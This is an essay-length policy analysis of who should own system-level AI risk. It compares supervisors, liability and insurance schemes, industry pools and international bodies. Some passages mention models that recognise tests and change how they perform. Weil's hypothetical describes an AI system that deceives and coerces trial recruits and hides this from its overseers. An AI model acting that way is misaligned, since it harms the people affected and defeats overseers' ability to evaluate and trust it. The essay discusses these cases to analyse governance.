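Model X scores 0.62 out of 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. It reliably refuses simple hostile requests but becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The laboratory would have to restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing code into the products' system until an independent audit. It also couldn't give the model new users or tools, and the model would need an independent evaluation before receiving a new score.

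### What nobody can measure yet

A developer can count the operations it used to train a model, but there are no agreed rules for scoring autonomy or reach. Mehta wants tables that would lead any trained evaluator to the same score, but nobody has written them. With the ranges in the example, Model X's score could be anywhere from 1.65 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵, nearly a fourfold difference. The thresholds and the weights for testers' access are also only illustrations. Safe behaviour is also hard to measure because some models can recognise a test and change how they perform.

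The scale has a flaw that better data wouldn't fix. It scores autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced or most widely used system, so if every model doubled its reach, every reach score would stay the same. If only the market leader doubled its reach, Model X's reach score would halve and it would drop out of the strictest tier, although nothing about it had changed. Mehta considers relative scoring an advantage because it keeps up with the sector. A fixed scale for reach, such as the number of hospitals or banks that depend on a model, would show more clearly that the total danger had grown.

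A supervisor also has to know how models are connected. Five models that each score 3 × 10²⁵ would all stay below the strictest tier, and their total would be the same whether they were independent or versions of one model. The clearinghouse is supposed to track shared training data, cloud providers, tools and underlying models. Mehta acknowledges that nobody has these measurements yet, and that bank supervisors needed decades of regular reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

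### Who comes nearest to the job now

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can't designate OpenAI or Anthropic, because it can designate only companies that are mainly in finance. The council has a working group on AI. In Europe, ESRB (2025), a report by an advisory committee, examines AI as a danger to financial stability. Neither body is responsible for hospitals that all depend on the same model.

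Other national bodies come closer, but none satisfies all five ownership questions:

| | Duty | Information | Authority | Incentive | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US task force** | To follow up voluntary pledges | No right to the auditors' reports | Can't penalise a company | Political pressure to stay ahead of China | To the president |
| **US standards centre (CAISI)** | To set standards and test for certain dangers | What developers agree to share | None over developers | A remit that favours innovation | To the Commerce Department |
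| **UK AI Security Institute** | To research and test advanced AI | What developers agree to share | None over developers | Needs developers' goodwill | To ministers |
| **EU AI Office** | To enforce the AI Act and watch for unforeseen risks | Can demand it | Can restrict a model | Short of staff, so prefers dialogue | To the Commission and the EU's courts |
| **China's internet regulator** | To control public AI services and their content | Companies register before release | Can have a service suspended | Must also support China's AI industry | To the Communist Party leadership |

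The US task force under the director of national intelligence has the president's attention, which standards bodies usually lack. But the deadlines it agreed to under the White House Accord cover only each company's own controls.

Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, could receive incident reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more technical knowledge, could evaluate them. In 2025 the government narrowed CAISI's focus to standards, innovation and demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Neither agency can require developers to report incidents, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and become law later.

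The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise but no power to give developers orders. The Financial Policy Committee can give orders to financial regulators, and already monitors how far banks depend on the same outside suppliers. Together, the two bodies could find out how many British banks use the same AI model and limit the danger this creates. Hospitals and schools would still have no equivalent committee.

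The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's main regulator for public AI services. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers a public chatbot that could sway opinion. Officials can therefore see many services at once. But the measures exclude models that companies don't offer to the public. A regulator whose priorities include controlling political speech may also have little interest in whether the country's hospitals rely on different models.

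The EU's AI Office comes closest to supervising the whole AI sector, because the law gives it both information and authority. It can tell a developer to fix its model, but unlike the UK committee, it can't set limits for a whole sector, such as a cap on how many of Europe's hospitals use the same model.

### Capture, abuse and false precision

A sector supervisor could suffer regulatory capture, because the few rich companies it oversees would know more about AI than it does and could lobby it and hire its staff. To counter this, Mehta proposes waiting periods before officials can join a laboratory, disclosure of private meetings, technical experts on the supervisor's staff, and lighter rules for small developers.

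These measures would help, but the first could conflict with the third. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many would be reluctant to join a supervisor if they couldn't work for a laboratory for two years afterwards. The supervisor would probably also have to offer higher pay. The whole US council has a budget of $9.3 million for 2027, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), although its member agencies do much of the work.

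The supervisor could also abuse its power. A government that received reports on every laboratory's most dangerous discoveries could use them for spying, demand secret access to models, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Putting the job under an intelligence chief makes this more worrying, because intelligence agencies themselves want ways to break into computers.

Mehta proposes strict limits on how officials can use the data, and would keep models and users' data out of the reports. Companies could challenge decisions in court, and the supervisor's powers would expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Expiry is a good protection against abuse, but it would also let the industry remove its supervisor by blocking one vote. The US council's designations disappeared within a few years even without an expiry date. A better safeguard may be to separate the jobs, so that the body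 collecting reports can't punish companies and has no role in intelligence.

A score such as 6.4 × 10²⁵ also looks more precise than it is, because two of its three inputs are rough judgements. Mehta accepts that the scheme could give false assurance, but replies that the scores are a starting point for pilot exercises, which would show whether they predict anything. Banks have long gamed their own risk estimates as well. Under international rules, a bank that uses its own models must now report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation. An AI supervisor could likewise publish a standard score beside the laboratory's own.

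The reply works if officials use the scores to decide where to look first, but less well if a score triggers restrictions automatically, because a laboratory would then have a strong incentive to dispute whether its model's autonomy was 0.70 or 0.60. Bennett and colleagues write that no set of indicators can be a perfect guide to systemic risk even in finance, where the UK committee discusses the figures before it decides. Mehta would similarly leave the final decision on the sector-wide buffers to officials, who would have to explain it publicly.

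### Resilience instead of central control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that central control is the right aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient by building defences in many places. When a model writes an email, for example, it's hard to tell whether a criminal will use it for fraud, but the recipient's email filter may catch it.

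This argument is strong against a supervisor that approves a single safety test for everybody. If the test misses a fault, every laboratory can pass with that fault, and the supervisor has created its own monoculture. Resilience also suits cumulative harms, because a hospital can have its doctors keep practising reading scans without waiting for proof that AI is eroding the skill.

But many defences are public goods, like the safeguard that none of the ten firms would buy. Fallbacks can also fail together. If 50 hospitals each pay for a second AI provider and 40 choose the same one, every hospital has acted sensibly, but only someone who can see all 50 contracts will notice the shared dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers and closer monitoring of AI failures, so they disagree with Mehta more about what a central body should be able to order than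 about collecting information.

One compromise would be to centralise the information and leave most of the remedies to others. Mehta notes that the clearinghouse could work with *regulatory markets*, an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments license competing private regulators. Different regulators could try different tests, while the clearinghouse compared the results. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need to be able to withdraw a regulator's licence. The clearinghouse would also need at least the power to tell some of the 40 hospitals to choose a different fallback in their contracts.

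## Liability and insurance when no single party is to blame

A supervisor tries to prevent harm, whereas liability makes whoever caused it pay afterwards. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even when no official is watching. David Sacks prefers product liability for this reason.

The argument is most convincing when one company's product injures one person. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. It is much harder to sue over system-level harm.

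### What a claimant has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, that it breached this duty, and that the claimant suffered damage as a result.

In the earlier example of a correlated failure, three chatbots wrongly told people that a bank had frozen withdrawals. If the bank sued the developers, it could easily show damage. A duty of care would be harder to establish, because courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. To prove a breach, the bank would need to know how each developer had tested its model, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, observe that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing and safety measures. Each developer could also answer that the other two chatbots would have started the bank run anyway. Courts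 sometimes relax the causal test when several causes would each have been enough, but the bank would still have to show that each chatbot could have started the run alone.

A developer might also claim that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that courts should ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, since AI companies know their systems can fail in unexpected ways and sell them anyway.

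When AI developers race each other, a negligence claim usually fails on causation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta releases an open model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that does harm. The victims might win against OpenAI, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable for adding to the pressure. Breach is also hard to prove, because if every developer cuts its testing, each one's testing looks normal. Courts can reject that excuse, as a US appeals court did in *T.J. Hooper* (1932) when it held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radios, although few other owners had fitted them. But a claimant would still have to show what more testing would have found.

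Victims of cumulative harm can fail to prove causation even when the total damage is certain. Suppose 150 of a chatbot's heavy users have a breakdown this year, and 100 would have had one without it. The chatbot caused 50 breakdowns, but the chance that it caused any particular person's is only one in three. Civil courts usually require a chance above one half, so all 150 could lose. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) proposes joint lawsuits for injuries that only group statistics can reveal. The company could then pay for 50 breakdowns, and the 150 people would share the money. This requires a reliable estimate of how many breakdowns would have happened anyway, which research on social media suggests will be hard to get.

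Strict liability removes one of these obstacles, because the claimant no longer has to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove what happened inside a laboratory when they have no access to the evidence. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a state law drafted for the institute, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

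Weil adds that negligence law rewards only established precautions, and nobody has yet established how to make very capable AI safe. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it also has a reason to look for new precautions. But strict liability doesn't help the bank show which chatbot caused the run. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in AI claims.

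### A company can't lose more than it has

Even a perfect court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would save society twice its cost.

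A company worth *W* that might cause a larger amount of damage, *D*, bears at most *W*/*D* of the expected harm. For a company worth $100 billion and damage of $1 trillion, that is a tenth. The company also gains nothing by reducing the damage unless it can bring it below $100 billion. A plan that would limit the damage to $300 billion would save other people $700 billion, but the company would go bankrupt either way.

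Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. An AI company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of that value depends on expected future profits, which investors would no longer expect after a catastrophe.

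### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without knowing which of them caused the harm. Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least ten years later. By then, few could find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California adapted a rule from an older case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. Each hunter was liable unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. Applying that rule to five of the 200 companies that made the drug DES would have been unfair, so the court changed it. A woman who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug could recover from each company in proportion to its market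 share, unless that company proved it couldn't have made the pills in question.

The dissenting judges objected that a company might pay a woman it had almost certainly never harmed. The majority answered that each company's total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused. If 1,000 women each won $1 million, a company that made a tenth of the DES would pay each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total. It would owe about the same amount if it paid full damages to only the 100 or so women harmed by its own pills.

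Lior thinks the rule would suit AI because a few companies dominate the industry and their models are similar. It would also give developers a reason to keep good records, since a company that could show its model wasn't involved wouldn't pay. But every company made DES to the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the harm each one did. If two chatbots have equal shares and one makes ten times as many mistakes, the careful developer would pay as much as the careless one.

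Few courts have been willing to extend market-share liability even to other ordinary products. *Beyond Market Share Liability* notes that courts have insisted on perfectly interchangeable products, and proposes dividing damages by the risk each product posed. *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability* (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991) recounts how Illinois's highest court rejected the rule even for DES. The rule helps DES daughters who cannot identify the maker of the pills their mothers took. AI claimants may not have that problem, because a chat log usually shows which model someone used. The difficulty in the bank's case is that all three chatbots took part.

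### Industry pools for nuclear accidents and oil spills

An industry can also agree on a shared bill in advance. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear plant is responsible for damage to the public, and after a severe release it must give up most of its legal defences. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes who pays:

| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
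|---|---|
| **First $500 million** | The plant's private insurers |
| **Up to about $16.3 billion** | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| **Anything more** | Congress decides |

The first layer pays quickly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No accident has reached the second layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage.

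The second layer gives every owner a small stake in the safety of every other plant, but it charges a well-run reactor as much as a badly run one. Critics see the limit on the industry's total liability as a subsidy. Weil thinks copying this limit for AI would be a mistake, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. He thinks the scheme makes sense for compensating victims, but that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A pool of $16.3 billion would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster.

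Oil-spill funds charge a different group, the companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Under the international system, a tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must carry insurance. If that isn't enough, a fund financed by those companies pays more. A fisherman who has lost his catch can therefore claim without finding out who was careless.

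Companies pay into the fund by the tonne of oil they receive, whatever the condition of the ship that carried it, so their payments do little to make shipping safer. Compensation is also capped. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available, while Spain's supreme court later put the damage at well over €1 billion.

A levy on AI companies' revenue could similarly pay for some cumulative harms without a culprit, such as retraining doctors who have lost the ability to read scans. But these harms would be harder to identify than an oil slick, because the fund's managers would have to decide how much of a doctor's lost skill, or a teenager's loneliness, AI had caused. And because the levy would be based on revenue, a company that made its product less harmful would still pay the same amount.

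### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the guaranty fund that US insurers pay into when one of them fails.

Suppose there are five companies like the one in the earlier example, each worth $100 billion and each with a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. If one causes that damage, all five lose everything, and the victims get $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Each company's expected liability rises from $100 million to $500 million, because it now also pays for damage caused by the other four.

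A company's financial reason to reduce its own risk doesn't change, because removing that risk still saves it only $100 million. But removing the risk now also saves each of the other four companies $100 million. If the safeguard costs $300 million, the five could pay $60 million each, and each would be $40 million better off. Under ordinary liability, the other four would have had no financial reason to contribute.

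The best argument for shared liability is that it makes a rival's carelessness expensive for every company. Friedman expects companies to share safety tools, agree on audits and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large US law firms have done. But the safeguard is still a public good among the five companies, so they would have to make and enforce an agreement. Friedman therefore suggests an exemption from competition law.

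Friedman would charge riskier companies more, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These factors track a company's size more closely than how careful it is, so a small, reckless laboratory could pay less than a large, careful one. The formula would also need some measure of safety.

Companies would also have to watch one another's safety without learning how close the race is, which again points to an independent inspector.

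The scheme could also make companies less careful if they expected their rivals to rescue them. Friedman's main answer is that nobody else should pay until the company at fault has run out of money. He allows exceptions because that company might be close to an important safety discovery, but every company in trouble would claim to qualify for an exception.

Two other weaknesses matter more for system-level risks. Someone must first win a case against one company, so if no one can prove which company caused a harm, the companies never share its cost. If a fault in all five companies' models causes the disaster, no financially healthy rival is left to pay. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's research, the reply to a suggestion of joint liability is that it would raise the largest harm companies could pay for by less than ten times.

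### Charging for near misses

Weil would make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller accident reveals that it took that risk. In his example, an AI system recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

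The company at fault pays while it still has the money, so it has a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk itself. Ordinary damages don't provide that reason once the possible harm exceeds the company's wealth.

Current law is an obstacle to such an award. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award many times the actual harm, which in this example would be 200 times. The 0.2% estimate would also be very hard to prove. If the jury believed an expert who said 0.02%, the damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed.

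There may also be few near misses to punish. If only one in ten risky deployments led to a near miss that courts could punish, the company would pay an average of $200 million per deployment for a risk with $2 billion in expected harm. Courts could multiply the damages by ten, but then the bill might exceed what the company owns. A company could also save money by preventing the small accidents that reveal a system's danger while leaving the system just as dangerous. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning.

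### Insurers started to withdraw

Weil would also require AI developers to carry insurance in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, couldn't deploy its model. This would give the insurer, an outside party, a financial reason to be cautious.

In 2025 and 2026, many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked their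 policies. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Correlated failure helps explain why insurers are retreating from AI coverage. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI fault this year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the faults are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is well under 1%. If all the clients use one model and it fails them all together, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge clients for doing so.

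Spreading clients across AI providers may not solve this. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, who warn that losses can be correlated even when the providers differ. This fits the evidence that different companies' models make many of the same mistakes.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, and a few first ask how clients manage their use of it. But CSIS puts the upper limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly had cover of about $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. For catastrophic losses that hit many clients at once, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop similar to the Price-Anderson Act. That would expose taxpayers to a private industry's risks, so it should at least come with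 conditions on how companies use AI.

Insurers miss an opportunity when they exclude AI, because they no longer need to ask which models their customers use. An insurer that covers AI losses at 1,000 hospitals has a good reason to ask, and to charge more when too many hospitals use the same model. Almost nobody else has both contracts with the hospitals and a financial stake in which models they use.

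Insurers might not have done the job well, though. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points to cyber insurance, where insurers had little data on attacks and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Competition made this worse, because clients could go to an insurer that asked fewer questions. Insurers also sent in lawyers after an attack, which helped limit clients' liability but did little to prevent further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory incident reporting, which would give insurers and regulators better data.

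### Can a bill prevent a catastrophe?

Compensation can't undo a catastrophe, and none will be paid if the catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the courts. Weil replies that a company changes its behaviour because it expects to pay, not because it has paid. This is a good reply for losses a company could afford, and sharing liability across the industry extends it to losses the industry could afford. Beyond that point, larger losses don't increase what companies can be made to pay, and a company that expects an enormous reward may accept that liability.

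The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies will monitor one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Sharing the bill for accidents was probably not their main reason, because each reactor's share for an accident at another plant was then only $5 million. The operators had more to fear from the public opposition and stricter regulation that would follow a second accident. Sharing the bill may therefore work best where companies already expect one firm's disaster to damage them all.

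Liability does even less to address AI races and slow social damage. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that neither pressure on rivals nor election interference is likely to lead to a successful claim. He also accepts that liability alone won't produce enough safety research, because everyone benefits from the results.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares compensation schemes for vaccines, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, and concludes that no single model is enough for AI harms that cross borders. Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability, shared funds, rules that direct claims to a particular party, and risk-sharing between countries. Each part has drawbacks. For example, directing every claim to one company is simpler for victims but could ruin a start-up that built a medical chatbot on someone else's faulty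 model. Tran doesn't propose a specific design, partly because rivalry between states makes agreement unlikely.

Combining Friedman's and Weil's proposals would come closer to making one party responsible for a catastrophe. If the law required every frontier developer to have insurance, and the developers' joint insurer could refuse to cover a careless member, the insurer could stop a dangerous deployment before it did harm. It would have information, authority and a strong incentive to act, at least for losses its members could afford. But the developers would control the insurer, so a public body would have to check that it refused cover to dangerous members and didn't use that power to keep out new competitors.

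## Dividing responsibility among countries

A government's authority extends only to its borders or, as with the EU's AI Act, to its market. If the United States required every AI developer to carry insurance, a developer that no insurer would cover could move to a country without that rule, and its model could still do harm in the United States.

How countries should share the work of preventing such harm depends on the kind of work. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes several kinds of global public good. Some depend on the *single best effort*. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe. Others depend on the *sum of efforts*, as with cutting greenhouse gases. Still others depend on the *weakest effort*. Smallpox could have spread again from any country that still had it, so the world was safe only once every country had eliminated it.

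### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

Suppose three countries put 9, 4 and 1 units of effort into a danger they share. The protection they get, and the best use of one more unit, depend on which effort counts:

| What counts | Protection now | If the strongest country adds 1 | If the weakest country adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best effort** | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| **Sum of efforts** | 14 | 15 | 15 |
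| **Weakest effort** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, applies these categories to AI. Research comes closest to best effort, because once someone invents a way to detect deception in a model, nobody else has to invent it again. A state that gains enough from the invention may pay for it alone, so countries mainly need an arrangement for sharing the results.

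Sharing can be difficult because a technique for seeing inside a model may also help people build a stronger one, so a state may keep the technique from rivals. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states first share work that is easier to separate from AI's abilities, such as test protocols and shutdown mechanisms, and pass more sensitive results through trusted intermediaries.

Preventing cumulative harms depends on the combined efforts of all countries. Each country gets only a small part of the benefit from its own restraint, so a treaty would need to give each one a share of the work and penalise those that didn't do it. But many of these harms occur within a single country. If French doctors lose the ability to read scans, French patients suffer, and the French government can deal with it without a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began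 with national or regional rules, and think that starting locally also keeps it clear who is responsible.

Containing dangerous models depends mostly on the weakest effort. Suppose 20 countries have developers with such a model. In 19 of them, the chance that it escapes or is stolen is 0.1% a year, but in the twentieth it is 5%. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 6.8%. If the 19 careful countries halve their own risk, the total falls only to 5.9%. If the careless country cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to 2.9%. The careful countries would therefore do better to spend money on the careless one than on themselves, as rich countries did when they helped poorer ones eliminate smallpox. They would also need to inspect it, because a government that wants to attract AI companies might accept the money and keep its rules lax.

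For now, few countries could be the weak point in training the largest models, because computing power is so concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. But once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, people can run the model in many more places.

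A race between states fits none of the three categories well because it calls for restraint, which Barrett treats as a separate problem. The states that must show restraint are the ones in the lead, which is one reason to be careful with the phrase "global public good". Blomquist and colleagues warn that the phrase could dilute the responsibility of the few states and companies that can do the most. If all 193 countries are responsible for the pace of AI development, the two that largely set it can each blame the others.

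### Who does what at the end of 2026

One of the UN's two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence each year. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing its 40 members. The panel published its first report in July. Tanner and colleagues write that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the evidence. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. If the panel only reports evidence, somebody else has to decide when there is enough of it to act on.

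The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. According to a UN summary, the co-chairs found agreement on four points, including that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. That is true, but it doesn't specify who should do which part.

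The next co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a UN review in September 2027. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May and has no mandate to meet after that. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that many participants in Geneva called for coordination but said very little about where countries should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security.

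Nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI institutes in November 2024. Their experts compare testing methods and have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in 2025. The network could put the same questions to many companies' models and look for shared mistakes, which no developer has a duty to do. But several of its members see unreleased models only with the developer's permission, and China wasn't among the founders.

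The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in 2025, the United States and the UK refused to sign the final statement. New Delhi hosted the summit in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next one. Each host largely sets its own agenda, so nobody has a lasting duty to check whether promises from the previous summit were kept.

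The G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary reporting scheme, in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes developers' answers to the scheme's questionnaire. At a panel in New Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But the G7 leaders' statements in June 2026 didn't mention the scheme.

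The only treaty among these arrangements is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the UK and the United States have signed it. States can choose how to apply the convention to private companies and can leave out national security, which covers much of what could go wrong in a race between states.

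| | Members | Power | Ownership questions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts | Publishes assessments | Duty to act, authority |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | Holds discussions | Duty to act, information, authority |
| **Network of AI institutes** | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Develops and compares tests | Duty to act, authority |
| **Summits** | Whoever attends | Issue declarations | Duty, authority, answerability |
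| **Hiroshima reporting** | Developers that volunteer | Publishes their answers | Authority, answerability |
| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify it | Binds states, but can't penalise them | Information, authority over developers |

None of them can order a developer to change a model. Some gaps would be easier to fill than others. Governments could require the network of institutes to test for shared mistakes without giving it any power over companies, but authority over the leading developers would need the consent of the United States and China.

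China and the United States have been building separate international groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The US-led Pax Silica, with 24 signatories, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither group has taken responsibility for preventing correlated failures or slowing a race.

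### Climate panel, nuclear inspectorate or joint laboratory

Most proposals for a stronger body borrow from an existing organisation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, reviews the science and leaves policy to governments. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the need to balance governments' desire for assessments that take account of politics with scientists' need for freedom from political influence.

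The UN's AI panel already does a job similar to the IPCC's, and it reports every year, whereas the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full set of reports. A stronger version of the panel could have the right to see developers' test results and incident records. It could then be responsible for finding out how large a system-level risk is, but not for the risk itself, because it couldn't make anyone reduce it. Governments might not act on its findings even if they accepted them, since they agreed on the basic facts of climate change for decades while emissions kept rising.

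The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspectors who compare the nuclear material that a state declares with what they find at its sites. An AI agency could do something similar with chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. If its owner declares training runs that add up to 10²⁵ operations for that month, an inspector can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

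Companies use chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so an inspector would need a way to tell the two apart. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the size at which a data centre is worth inspecting would fall each year. Once trained, a model is easier to hide than uranium because its weights fit on a few disks.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts the strictest inspections on states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them only at sites they offer. With AI, the leading countries are the ones that most need inspecting. The IAEA also can't punish anyone. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. North Korea, for example, expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and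 tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

An AI inspectorate could have the duty and the information to watch for dangerous training runs, but its authority would have to come from the states it was watching. It could still be very useful in a race, where each side needs to know that the other is holding back.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for work whose success depends on the single best effort. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and its scientists publish their results. A "CERN for AI" could run a safety research programme and give scientists from countries without large AI companies access to powerful models. Its member states would have to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish.

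A more ambitious version would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. If this worked, it would end the race, whereas a joint laboratory that merely competed with existing companies would add another competitor. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody else was building such AI, and any mistake in the laboratory's model would affect everyone who used it. It would also be expensive. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that one future training run could require $100 billion of capital, more than 50 times CERN's annual budget.

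### One central body or many

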